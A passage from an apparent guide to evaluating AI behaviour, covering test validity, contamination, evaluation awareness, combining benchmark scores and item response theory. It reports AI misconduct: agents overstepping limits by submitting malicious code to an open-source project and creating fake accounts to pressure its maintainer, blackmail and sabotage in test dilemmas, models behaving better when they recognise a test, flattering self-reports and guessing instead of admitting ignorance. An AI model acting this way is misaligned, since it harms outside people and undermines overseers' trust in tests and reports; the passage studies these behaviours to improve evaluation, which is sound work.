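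Small changes in the method can matter as much as the definition. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The neutral follow-up in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* changed only 4–11%. The company should therefore name the behaviour and method when it reports model A's 0.90. It can defend the claim that the model "kept a correct answer when a traveller disputed it in conversation", but it would need evidence from several other probes to claim that the model "isn't sycophantic".

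### Training on material like the test

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. On a capability probe, the model may then recall answers that it couldn't work out. On a propensity probe, it may have learned to behave well only in situations that look like the test. In Bean and colleagues' review, 38.2% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, so the risk is widespread.

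In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models on material resembling the test. The test used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation in similar dilemmas, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the training replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

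Training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, though anyone looking only at that test would think the problem was nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the warning sign without removing much of the problem.

They also built a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on it improved the test score as much as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and gave better results in the broader audit. The two trained models therefore differed in their general behaviour, but their similar test scores didn't show this.

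The same pattern appeared in a released model. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

The company usually can't inspect a provider's training data, but it can keep its own items private and write new ones that differ in more than wording. If a model reports failed refunds correctly but misreports failed seat reservations, it may have learned the refund scenario rather than how to report truthfully.

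### Asking a model and watching it act

Asking an assistant whether it would admit that a refund had failed would take much less work than building a test copy of the booking system. A security incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 gave researchers an unusually clear case for testing whether such answers match behaviour.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. The runs covered seven models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and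 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the incident in a simulation from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. In long tasks, a summary replaces the older messages, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the situation.

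After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they called an attack harmful. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. The replay also covers only cybersecurity tasks, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur elsewhere. But it shows that a model's answer to a direct question can't substitute for an agent test.

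*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models describe their own behaviour, using nine evaluations and twelve model setups. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each academic subject and compared those rates with the model's predictions. The correlation between prediction and behaviour averaged only 0.04 across all the evaluations, and rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items.

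That improvement didn't come from self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves. Where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, they put their own rates about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. An answer such as "I would always tell the traveller" is therefore mostly a statement about how AI assistants tend to behave, with a favourable bias added.

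Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from descriptions of the original tests and measured the models on those. The results correlated only weakly with the original ones, at 0.14 on average, although the correlation reached 0.56 for tests of agents facing ethical dilemmas. These correlations measure how well the new scenarios predicted which situations were riskiest for a model, so a set with a low correlation could still give roughly the right overall rate. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that two probes written from the same description are interchangeable.

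### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, directly threatens external validity because the test itself becomes a difference that affects behaviour. Suppose model B recognises 60% of the agent items as tests and always reports truthfully on those, but does so only half the time on the rest. Its pass rate is:

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80

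This is the score the company saw. Model B wouldn't classify real travellers as testers, so it would report truthfully to them only 50% of the time. If model A identified none of the items as tests, its score of 0.60 would also hold with real travellers, and it would be the better choice. Adding more items of the same kind would make both scores more precise but wouldn't reveal that the ranking reverses in real use.

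Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also recognised the alignment test far more often, so the researchers couldn't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether training or awareness explains the improvement.

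Searching transcripts for signs of test awareness helps but can miss a lot. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its transcripts. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The true rate of awareness during the task could lie between these figures, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, and asking about the purpose may prompt it to work out the answer.

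A model may also conclude that its surroundings are simulated without realising that the test concerns its alignment. This could make its behaviour look worse, because an attack on a simulated person harms nobody. In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehaviour in such tests as important evidence. During the real incident, Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people.

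A score of zero needs the same scrutiny. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, delivering no malicious code in the 100 scenarios. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly rejected an attack as harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if an attack were easier.

### The dispute over anecdotes about scheming

Some striking evidence about AI behaviour comes from a few transcripts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The paper argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. It urges researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

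A vivid example can make people take a risk seriously when a table of percentages wouldn't. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who explained that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". But such an example doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs or what causes it.

The July incident is harder to dismiss as a contrived story, because Mythos 5 targeted real people and nobody had told it to deceive them. UK AISI calls this "possible, sustained, and new" but acknowledges that it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The conditions were unusual, and in some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within its scope, but agents misbehaved in other runs that had the necessary instructions.

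Later experiments address much of the complaint about anecdotes. Järviniemi and colleagues tested several models on 100 scenarios and measured rates, rather than relying on one dramatic transcript. Kutasov and colleagues went further towards a theory by comparing three possible causes of the blackmail, and concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools, and they suspect that the model treated the agent scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it.

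That explanation partly supports Summerfield and colleagues, since a model that continues a familiar plot needn't have a secret plan. The incident report likewise attributes Mythos 5's actions to persistence in solving its assigned task. Neither case establishes scheming in the sense of a covert, misaligned goal. The distinction matters a great deal to a developer choosing a remedy, though less to a victim of blackmail or malicious code. If the cause is a gap in training, better training may fix it, but a model with a hidden goal might learn to behave well only during tests.

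The strongest claims about motives are the least certain. Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's conduct a form of "motivated reasoning" because its invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would allow the attack to continue. They also found more of these arguments in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models, so low ability doesn't explain them. But much of the evidence comes from the model's own reasoning and answers, which the researchers couldn't verify independently.

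### What a narrow probe does well

A single failure can prove that a behaviour occurs. If model A tells one traveller in the test that a failed refund succeeded, the company knows that model A can misreport its work under those conditions. The company doesn't need a representative sample for this claim, or agreement about what honesty means, but someone should still read the transcript to rule out a broken test or scorer. No number of passes can prove that model A never misreports its work under those conditions, because the upper bound on the failure rate never reaches zero.

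Narrow probes can also detect regressions. Suppose the provider updates model A and its pass rate in the pressure family falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Even if the company treats the two runs as unrelated and corrects for the four wordings of each scenario, the fall is about 2.4 times its standard error. If nothing else in the setup changed, the update probably made the model worse at these items. The company can act on this without knowing whether the family measures a general trait. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the model did not get worse, especially if the provider may have trained the new version on similar items.

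The third use is to test a mechanism by changing one thing at a time. Kutasov and colleagues ran a research-sabotage scenario with different names for the AI, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the name wasn't Claude. This fits their theory that the model partly slipped out of the character that safety training had given it. The railway's comparison of hurried and unhurried travellers could likewise show that haste affects model A, even if the scenario were too artificial to predict the rate on the website.

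| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One failure, confirmed by reading the transcript | The model can behave this way under these conditions |
| No failures in *n* independent trials | The failure rate on such items is probably below about 3 ÷ *n* |
| A high pass rate on one probe | The model usually behaves this way on items of this design |
| A lower score on the same items after an update, with everything else unchanged | The update made this behaviour worse on these items |
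| A different score when only one detail changes | That detail affects the behaviour in this scenario |
| A good score after training on similar items | The training improved behaviour on such items |
| A model's description of what it would do | AI assistants in general may behave this way, with a favourable bias in the answer |
| Different methods agree about one behaviour and agree less about others | The scores reflect a behaviour that isn't tied to one method |
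| Good results on new situations unlike the training and earlier tests | The behaviour carries over to those situations, if the model didn't recognise the test |
| A random sample of real conversations, scored accurately | The model behaves this way with these users, until the model or its use changes |

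## Combining family scores with averages, ranks and minimums

The railway company has four scores for each model but will buy only one. Model A scores higher on holding correct answers and on not refusing harmless requests, while model B scores higher in the other two families. The company could choose using an *index*, a single number computed from the scores of several families, if it could agree on how to compute one.

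Statisticians have long faced most of the same problems when building indices to compare countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps. Applied to the railway's suite, its core advice is to make all scores point in the same direction, put them on a common scale, choose weights, choose a rule for combining them, and test how much the result depends on those choices.

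Five common rules disagree about which model is better:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all items | 0.863 | 0.825 | A |
| Average over families | 0.8125 | 0.8225 | B |
| Geometric mean of families | 0.800 | 0.822 | B |
| Lowest family score | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| Families won | 2 | 2 | Tie |

### Directions and scales

In every family in this suite, a pass means good behaviour. If a colleague had recorded the agent family's score as the share of misreported jobs (0.40 for A and 0.20 for B) and averaged it with the other scores without first subtracting it from 1, model A would appear to lead by 0.76 to 0.67.

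The four scores are all pass rates, so the company can add them as they are. A suite that mixed pass rates with reply times or ratings from 1 to 5 would have to convert them first. *Min-max* conversion gives the worst model in each family 0, the best model 1, and the others values in between. *Standardisation* expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average model. The OECD warns that one extreme value can distort min-max scores and that the method magnifies small differences. If the company compares only models A and B, min-max conversion turns a 2-point gap on inventing facts and a 20-point gap on truthful reporting into the same gap of 1, so the two models tie.

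Both conversions depend on which models take part. Fixed reference points avoid this, for instance 0 for the current assistant's score and 1 for the company's target score. Someone still has to choose those points, but adding a new model doesn't change the old models' scores.

Even pass rates aren't necessarily comparable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that an average rewards improvement on easy tasks more than on hard ones, because points on easy tasks take less effort to gain. Item difficulty also affects how much influence a family has. Suppose a tester adds 300 easy questions to the family on inventing facts, and both models pass them all. Their pass rates become 0.90 and 0.91, so the gap halves although neither model has changed. The family keeps its official weight but has half as much influence on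 which model leads.

### Weights

Model A leads the average over items because the pressure family supplies 42% of the items and the agent family only 5%. These weights reflect how easy each kind of item was to write, not a decision by the company that refunds matter so little. Averaging over families raises the agent family's weight to 25% and puts model B ahead. The OECD notes that equal weighting is still a form of weighting, and that builders may choose it because they have no evidence for any other weights.

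The weights in an average determine how much of one kind of failure the company accepts in return for less of another. With equal weights, it accepts one more misreported job per hundred in return for one fewer needless refusal per hundred, while with item weights it accepts eight more misreported jobs per hundred in return for one fewer abandoned answer per hundred. Staff can discuss these trade-offs if they know how often each situation arises and how much harm a failure does. If a misreported refund does ten times as much harm as a needless refusal, but the situation that tests for it arises a tenth as often, equal weights suit those two families.

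The result also depends on how the company divides the probes into families. If it splits the agent family into refunds and bookings, and each model has the same pass rate in both, there are five families and model B's lead grows from 0.010 to 0.048. If it instead splits the pressure family into fares and departure times, model A leads 0.830 to 0.822.

The OECD handbook describes a related problem, in which two indicators that measure the same thing give it double weight. But a high correlation isn't enough reason to drop one of them. In the handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may still measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

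Experts can also set the weights. In *budget allocation*, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the indicators, which works for up to about a dozen indicators. Other methods derive the weights from people's pairwise comparisons of the indicators or from the data. The handbook applies five methods to the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure that combines eight indicators such as patents and years of schooling. Norway came 5th, 9th, 12th, 13th or 16th out of 23 countries, depending on the method.

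### Averages and geometric means

In an average, a strength offsets a weakness at a constant rate. A country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators has the same average as one that scores 6 on all of them. The *geometric mean* multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which gives 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

Model A's geometric mean is (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.60)^(1/4), or 0.800, and model B's is 0.822. The geometric mean gives a developer more reason than the ordinary average does to work on the weakest family. Raising model A's truthful reporting score by five points would add 0.016 to its geometric mean, while the same gain on harmless requests would add 0.010. Either gain would add 0.0125 to the ordinary average.

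The geometric mean can reverse the ranking if the company uses failure rates instead of pass rates. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 0.141 for model A and 0.177 for model B, so model A leads because lower is now better. One very low rate pulls a geometric mean down sharply, which hurts a model when the rates are pass rates but helps it when they are failure rates, and model A fails only 5% of the harmless requests. The ordinary average gives the same order either way. Anyone who publishes a geometric mean should therefore say whether it was calculated from pass rates or failure rates.

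### How much the result depends on the choices

Model B's lead of 0.010 in the average over families is much smaller than its uncertainty. The error of the lead combines the errors of the four family gaps, including the correction for repeated wordings in the pressure family:

standard error = ¼ × √(0.0017 + 0.0010 + 0.0009 + 0.0080) = 0.027

The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −0.04 to 0.06. The last term comes from the agent family and makes up 69% of the variance, so the company should write more agent items if it wants a more precise index. Another 150 of them would reduce the standard error to about 0.019, whereas 1,200 more pressure items, with four wordings per scenario as before, would reduce it only to 0.025. Model A's lead in the average over items is also uncertain, at 0.038 with a standard error of 0.021.

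These errors do not include any uncertainty about the weights. The OECD recommends recalculating an index with many plausible weights, conversions and combining rules to see which results stay the same. If the company drew its four weights at random, with every combination equally likely, model B would lead about 53% of the time and model A 47%.

Finding the weight at which the lead changes is more useful. If the other three families share the remaining weight equally, model B leads whenever the agent family has more than 21% of the total. The company can then decide whether truthful reporting deserves more than about a fifth of the weight, instead of arguing about formulas. The threshold still depends on the gap estimated from the 50 agent items. If the true gap in that family were 0.10 instead of 0.20, the threshold would be 35%.

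Removing the agent family would also reverse the order, but removing any other family would not. The index may still be well built. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, cautions that a ranking may be easy to overturn either because the benchmark covers a wide range of abilities or because it relies too heavily on a few tasks.

### How a third model changes the ranking

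Many benchmarks use ranks to avoid the problem of scales. A model's *mean win rate* is the chance that it beats a randomly chosen opponent in a randomly chosen family. HELM has ranked models this way. Models A and B each win two families, so both have a win rate of 0.50.

Now suppose the company also considers model C, which scores 0.86, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.50. Model C is worse than model A in every family, so the company has no reason to buy it, but it beats model B in two families. Model A's win rate rises to 0.75, the average of 0.50 against B and 1.00 against C, while model B's stays at 0.50. Adding C therefore puts A ahead of B, even though neither model's scores have changed.

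A different salesperson could do the same for model B by adding model D, which scores 0.81, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.70. Model D is worse than B in every family but beats A in two. If the company compares A, B and D, model B has a win rate of 0.75 and model A has 0.50, so whoever chooses the third model can determine whether A or B wins.

Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, because adding model C, which averages 0.74, doesn't change the averages of models A and B. The problem remains with min-max conversion, where including C gives model A an average converted score of 0.79 and model B an average of 0.50.

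A weak competitor can reverse the order of the others, as well as break a tie. In an example that the OECD takes from the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn, seven indicators rank four countries. Under the *Borda count*, each indicator gives 3 points to its first country, 2 to its second and 1 to its third, so countries a, b, c and d get 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. If d is left out and the three places earn 2, 1 and 0 points, c gets 8 points, b gets 7 and a gets 6. Country a falls from first to last, even though it ranks above d on all seven indicators.

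In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) note that the Borda count gives the same ranking as the mean win rate. They looked for cases where adding a model reversed the order of two others, using HELM's data on the 57 subjects of MMLU and ranking models on accuracy, speed and output length. In world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

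Another rule ranks one model above another if it does better on most measures. Adding a third model can't affect that comparison, but the results may form a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures. The railway's data contain no cycle, but they don't give a consistent ranking either, because model B ties with both A and C although A beats C in all four families.

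### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no clever new formula can remove these problems entirely. His theorem is about voting, but families can take the place of voters and models the place of candidates. With at least three models and at least two families, no rule that uses only the ranking within each family can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent overall ranking for every possible set of family rankings.
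- If every family ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single family always determines the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how each family orders those two.

Win rates violate the last condition, as model C showed, and majority comparisons violate the first. The company could meet the other three conditions by ranking models on truthful reporting alone, but the other families would then have no effect on the ranking.

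Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages, because they use the size of each gap as well as the order. Zhang and Hardt call benchmarks that average scores *cardinal* and those based on ranks *ordinal*. But averaging scores means assuming that a point gained in one family makes up for a point lost in another. If that assumption is wrong, the family with the largest differences can dominate the index for no good reason.

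Arrow's first condition is also stricter than a benchmark needs, because it requires a rule to work even for patterns that never occur. Gordienko and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in which majority comparisons do work. One is a *single-peaked* pattern, in which the models can be lined up, such as from fast and inaccurate to slow and accurate, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks those on each side lower the further they are from it. This pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures the researchers tested. An evaluator can check for it before choosing a rule, but on this evidence shouldn't assume it.

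### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily irrelevant changes could alter the rankings in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They scored each benchmark's diversity from 0, if all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, if the rankings look random. For the ordinal benchmarks, they first ranked only the top fifth of the models, then added weaker ones. For the cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random labels, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order on that task.

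More diverse benchmarks had less stable rankings. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 for the cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for the ordinal ones. The changes could reverse the order of 12% of model pairs on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, and 54% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has a diversity of 0.82.

Those figures are close to the worst case, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes that would disturb each ranking most. Adding an ordinary new model would usually disturb it less. For the cardinal benchmarks, using random labels has exactly the same effect as lowering a task's weight, because both multiply all the gaps on the task by the same factor. So the result means that the choice of weights matters more when the tasks disagree, which is not a good reason to prefer tasks that all measure the same thing.

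The railway's index has this weakness too. Suppose the scorer in the agent family wrongly failed 10% of good reports and wrongly passed 10% of bad ones, for both models alike. Model A's score in that family would fall to 0.58 and model B's to 0.74. Both models would then average 0.8075 over the families, and B would lose its lead.

Evaluators can run the same tests on their own suites with *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that measures diversity and sensitivity to irrelevant changes. If they still want to publish win rates, they can compare every new model with the same fixed panel of opponents. The choice of panel still affects the ranking, but the release of a weak model no longer shifts it.

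### When strengths can't offset weaknesses

An assistant's willingness to explain how to pack kitchen knives does not help a traveller who wrongly believes that a refund went through. An organisation that thinks a strong result in one family cannot make up for a weak result in another needs a rule that limits or forbids such offsetting. The simplest rule is to report the lowest family score, which is 0.60 for model A and 0.80 for model B.

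The first version of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, graded each system on seven hazards and took the lowest grade as the overall grade. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, this was meant to reduce the risk of overstating a system's safety. Five of the 13 systems tested received the worst overall grade, "High risk", although only three of them were high-risk on every hazard.

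Version 1.0 gave up this rule. Ghosh and colleagues describe an overall grade based on the percentage of unacceptable replies across all twelve hazards together. The grade depends on a ratio:

relative ratio = system's percentage of unacceptable replies ÷ reference system's percentage

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unacceptable replies |
| Very Good | Ratio of at most 0.5 |
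| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

Under this rule, strong results in some categories can offset a serious weakness in another. Suppose the reference system gives unacceptable replies to 1% of the prompts in every category. Another system gives none in eleven categories but 5% in the category on child sexual exploitation. Its overall rate is about 0.42%, less than half of the reference system's, so its overall grade is "Very Good". Its grade for that hazard is "Poor", and under the first version's rule the system would have been rated high-risk overall.

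Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for non-technical people deciding whether to buy or release a system. These are also the people most likely to stop reading after the first grade. But MLCommons publishes the hazard grades beside the overall one, so a careful buyer can find the problem.

All grades except "Excellent" also depend on other companies' models. The reference score is the worse score of the two best systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. As small open models become safer, the standard rises, and an unchanged system could get a lower grade.

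However, using the lowest score exaggerates bad luck. A model with a true pass rate of 0.80 in all four of the railway's families would have a lowest measured score of about 0.76 on average, because at least one family usually comes out too low. Adding more families would lower it further. Scorer errors can also pull down the lowest score. When people checked 660 replies that the first AILuminate version had flagged as unsafe, only 358 were unsafe. Since the lowest hazard grade sets a system's overall grade, a cluster of false alarms in one hazard could lower the overall grade, though the reference model's replies also trigger false alarms.

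Using the lowest score also ignores the other families. A model that scored 0.60 everywhere would tie with model A. A *floor* is often more sensible. The company could require at least 0.75 in every family and then compare the averages of the models that qualify. Model A fails because of its 0.60 for truthful reporting. Model B qualifies with 0.80, but its true rate could easily be below 0.75. Ruling that out at the 95% level would take about 250 agent items with the same pass rate.

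A minimum can also apply within a single item. Artificial Analysis (2026) includes GDP.pdf, a test of work with professional documents, among its evaluations. The main GDP.pdf score is the share of tasks on which the reply meets every criterion on an expert's list. In September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2%. A model can score this low even if it meets most of the criteria. If it met each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time, it would complete only about 35% of tasks.

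### What an index can hide

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index that buyers often use to compare models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the same index score as Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. On the firm's knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, guessed on 92%. In November the firm ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second in the index, although that model guessed on 59%.

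The railway company would want to know this before buying, since its bicycle items test this behaviour. The model's high position in the index can still be correct, because the index mostly covers other things. In version 4.0, The Decoder reports, agent tasks, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability each counted for a quarter, and the knowledge test was only one of several components. A model that is excellent at programming can therefore rank near the top even if it often guesses.

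The guessing rate also needs context, because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 6 wrong answers, while one that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 20% of the rest gives 12. But if both models guessed at the same rates on the bicycle probe, the first would give more wrong answers, because none of those questions has an answer in the timetable.

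Index scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the models. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests for version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50. Someone comparing the two versions without reading the notes might think the best models had become much worse.

An average can make a shared weakness hard to see. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave its highest overall grade, C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of the eight companies it graded got more than a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. Averaging letter grades also requires converting them to numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses the American school scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B+ 3.3 and an F 0. This treats the step from B+ to A as worth 0.7 points on every subject, including both information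 sharing and existential safety.

### One number or a profile

The best argument for an index is that someone will combine the scores anyway. The railway has to choose one model, and a manager given four separate scores will weigh them privately, perhaps after deciding which supplier to favour. If the company publishes a formula before the run, it has to state how much it cares about each behaviour, and others can criticise the weights or try different ones.

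A single number also lets people follow progress and gives developers a common target. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how one benchmark, ImageNet, helped set off the deep learning boom in 2012. It quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable.

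An index also loses little information when the tests mostly agree. Shi and colleagues compared 16 combinations of models and agent software and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 67.1% of the variation in results across benchmarks. Some indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, assume this kind of agreement and estimate an underlying ability instead of taking a plain average.

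A *profile* reports every family separately, which is useful because different users need different weights. A museum whose assistant never handles money would sensibly prefer model A, while a ticket seller might prefer model B. Each can calculate its own index from the profile, but couldn't recover the family scores from an index. A developer also needs separate scores to know what to fix, because model A's overall score of 0.8125 doesn't show that its main problem is misreporting its own work.

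Averaging test scores hides much of the disagreement between them. Shi and colleagues' single dimension accounted for only 32.0% of the variation across 5,896 individual tasks. This share is probably lower than for benchmark averages partly because a handful of attempts at one task is a much noisier measure. But Shi and colleagues conclude that the averages also hide real differences in what models can do.

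A public index also gives developers a reason to train on whichever test raises it with the least effort. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats such training as vote manipulation, with tasks as the voters. On the railway's average over families, model A would need only three more passes out of 50 in the agent family to overtake model B, but 17 more out of 400 in the pressure family. The smallest family is therefore the easiest target. A profile would at least show which family had suddenly improved.

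The profile seems the better default for a suite like this, because four numbers are easy to read and the choice of weights decides the winner. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree that evaluators should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings easy for non-specialists to understand. The railway could publish the four pass rates with their intervals first, then an index with its weights and the 21% threshold at which the leader changes. Readers who care more or less about refunds than the company does could then see whether its choice would also be right for them.

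## Inferring underlying traits from many probes

An average counts every item in a family equally, and someone has to choose how much each family counts. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, instead uses the results to estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It can therefore place models on one scale even if they took different tests. But the evaluator has to assume that a hidden trait explains why models pass.

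### One trait and one item

In the two-parameter version, a model's chance of passing an item is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's level of the trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's *discrimination*. A model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of passing. Discrimination determines how fast that chance changes as θ moves away from b. Psychologists usually call θ "ability", but on a propensity probe it is a tendency, such as the tendency to keep a correct answer.

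Suppose two items in the railway's pressure family both have a difficulty of 0. In one, the traveller clearly insists on a wrong time, and a is 1.5. In the other, typing errors have garbled the complaint, so passing is partly luck, and a is 0.3.

| θ | Clear item (a = 1.5) | Garbled item (a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

A pass on the clear item is much better evidence of a high θ than a pass on the garbled one. Statisticians measure this evidence as *information*, which is a² × P × (1 − P) for each item. When θ equals b, one clear item gives as much information as 25 garbled ones. Fifty clear items whose b equals θ would estimate θ with a standard error of 0.19, compared with 0.94 for fifty garbled ones.

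Even a clear item gives little information if almost all models pass it or almost all fail it. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for someone writing 1,000 questions. If the questions are similar in difficulty, they measure ability precisely, but only within a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widely covers a wider range but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier.

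A negative discrimination means that better models fail the item more often. The usual cause is a fault in the item, such as a wrong answer key, so the item is worth rechecking.

### Estimating θ, a and b

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 (pass) or 0 (fail) in each cell. For any guess at the values of θ, a and b, the formula gives the probability of each result, which is P for a pass and 1 − P for a fail. Software multiplies these probabilities to get the *likelihood* and adjusts the guesses until the likelihood is as large as possible.

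Suppose a model passes an item with a difficulty of 0 and fails one with a difficulty of 2, and a is 1.5 for both. If θ were 0, the likelihood would be 0.50 × 0.95, or 0.48. If θ were 1, it would be 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67, which is the maximum. If the model had passed both items, a higher θ would always give a higher likelihood, so the estimate would grow without limit. Analysts prevent this with a prior or a penalty on extreme values.

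The results can't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. The analyst has to set the zero point and the unit by convention, and estimates from two separate analyses aren't comparable until someone has matched their scales.

Batzner and colleagues tried the method on item-level records from Every Eval Ever. They used a one-parameter version, which gives every item the same discrimination, and fitted it separately to three datasets: GPQA Diamond (198 items, 69 models), JudgeBench (350 items, 55 models) and Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game (63 items, 46 models). The Wordle items were generally harder and varied more in difficulty. Batzner and colleagues suggest that GPQA may soon go from hard to saturated, while Wordle Arena will probably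 keep producing challenging cases.

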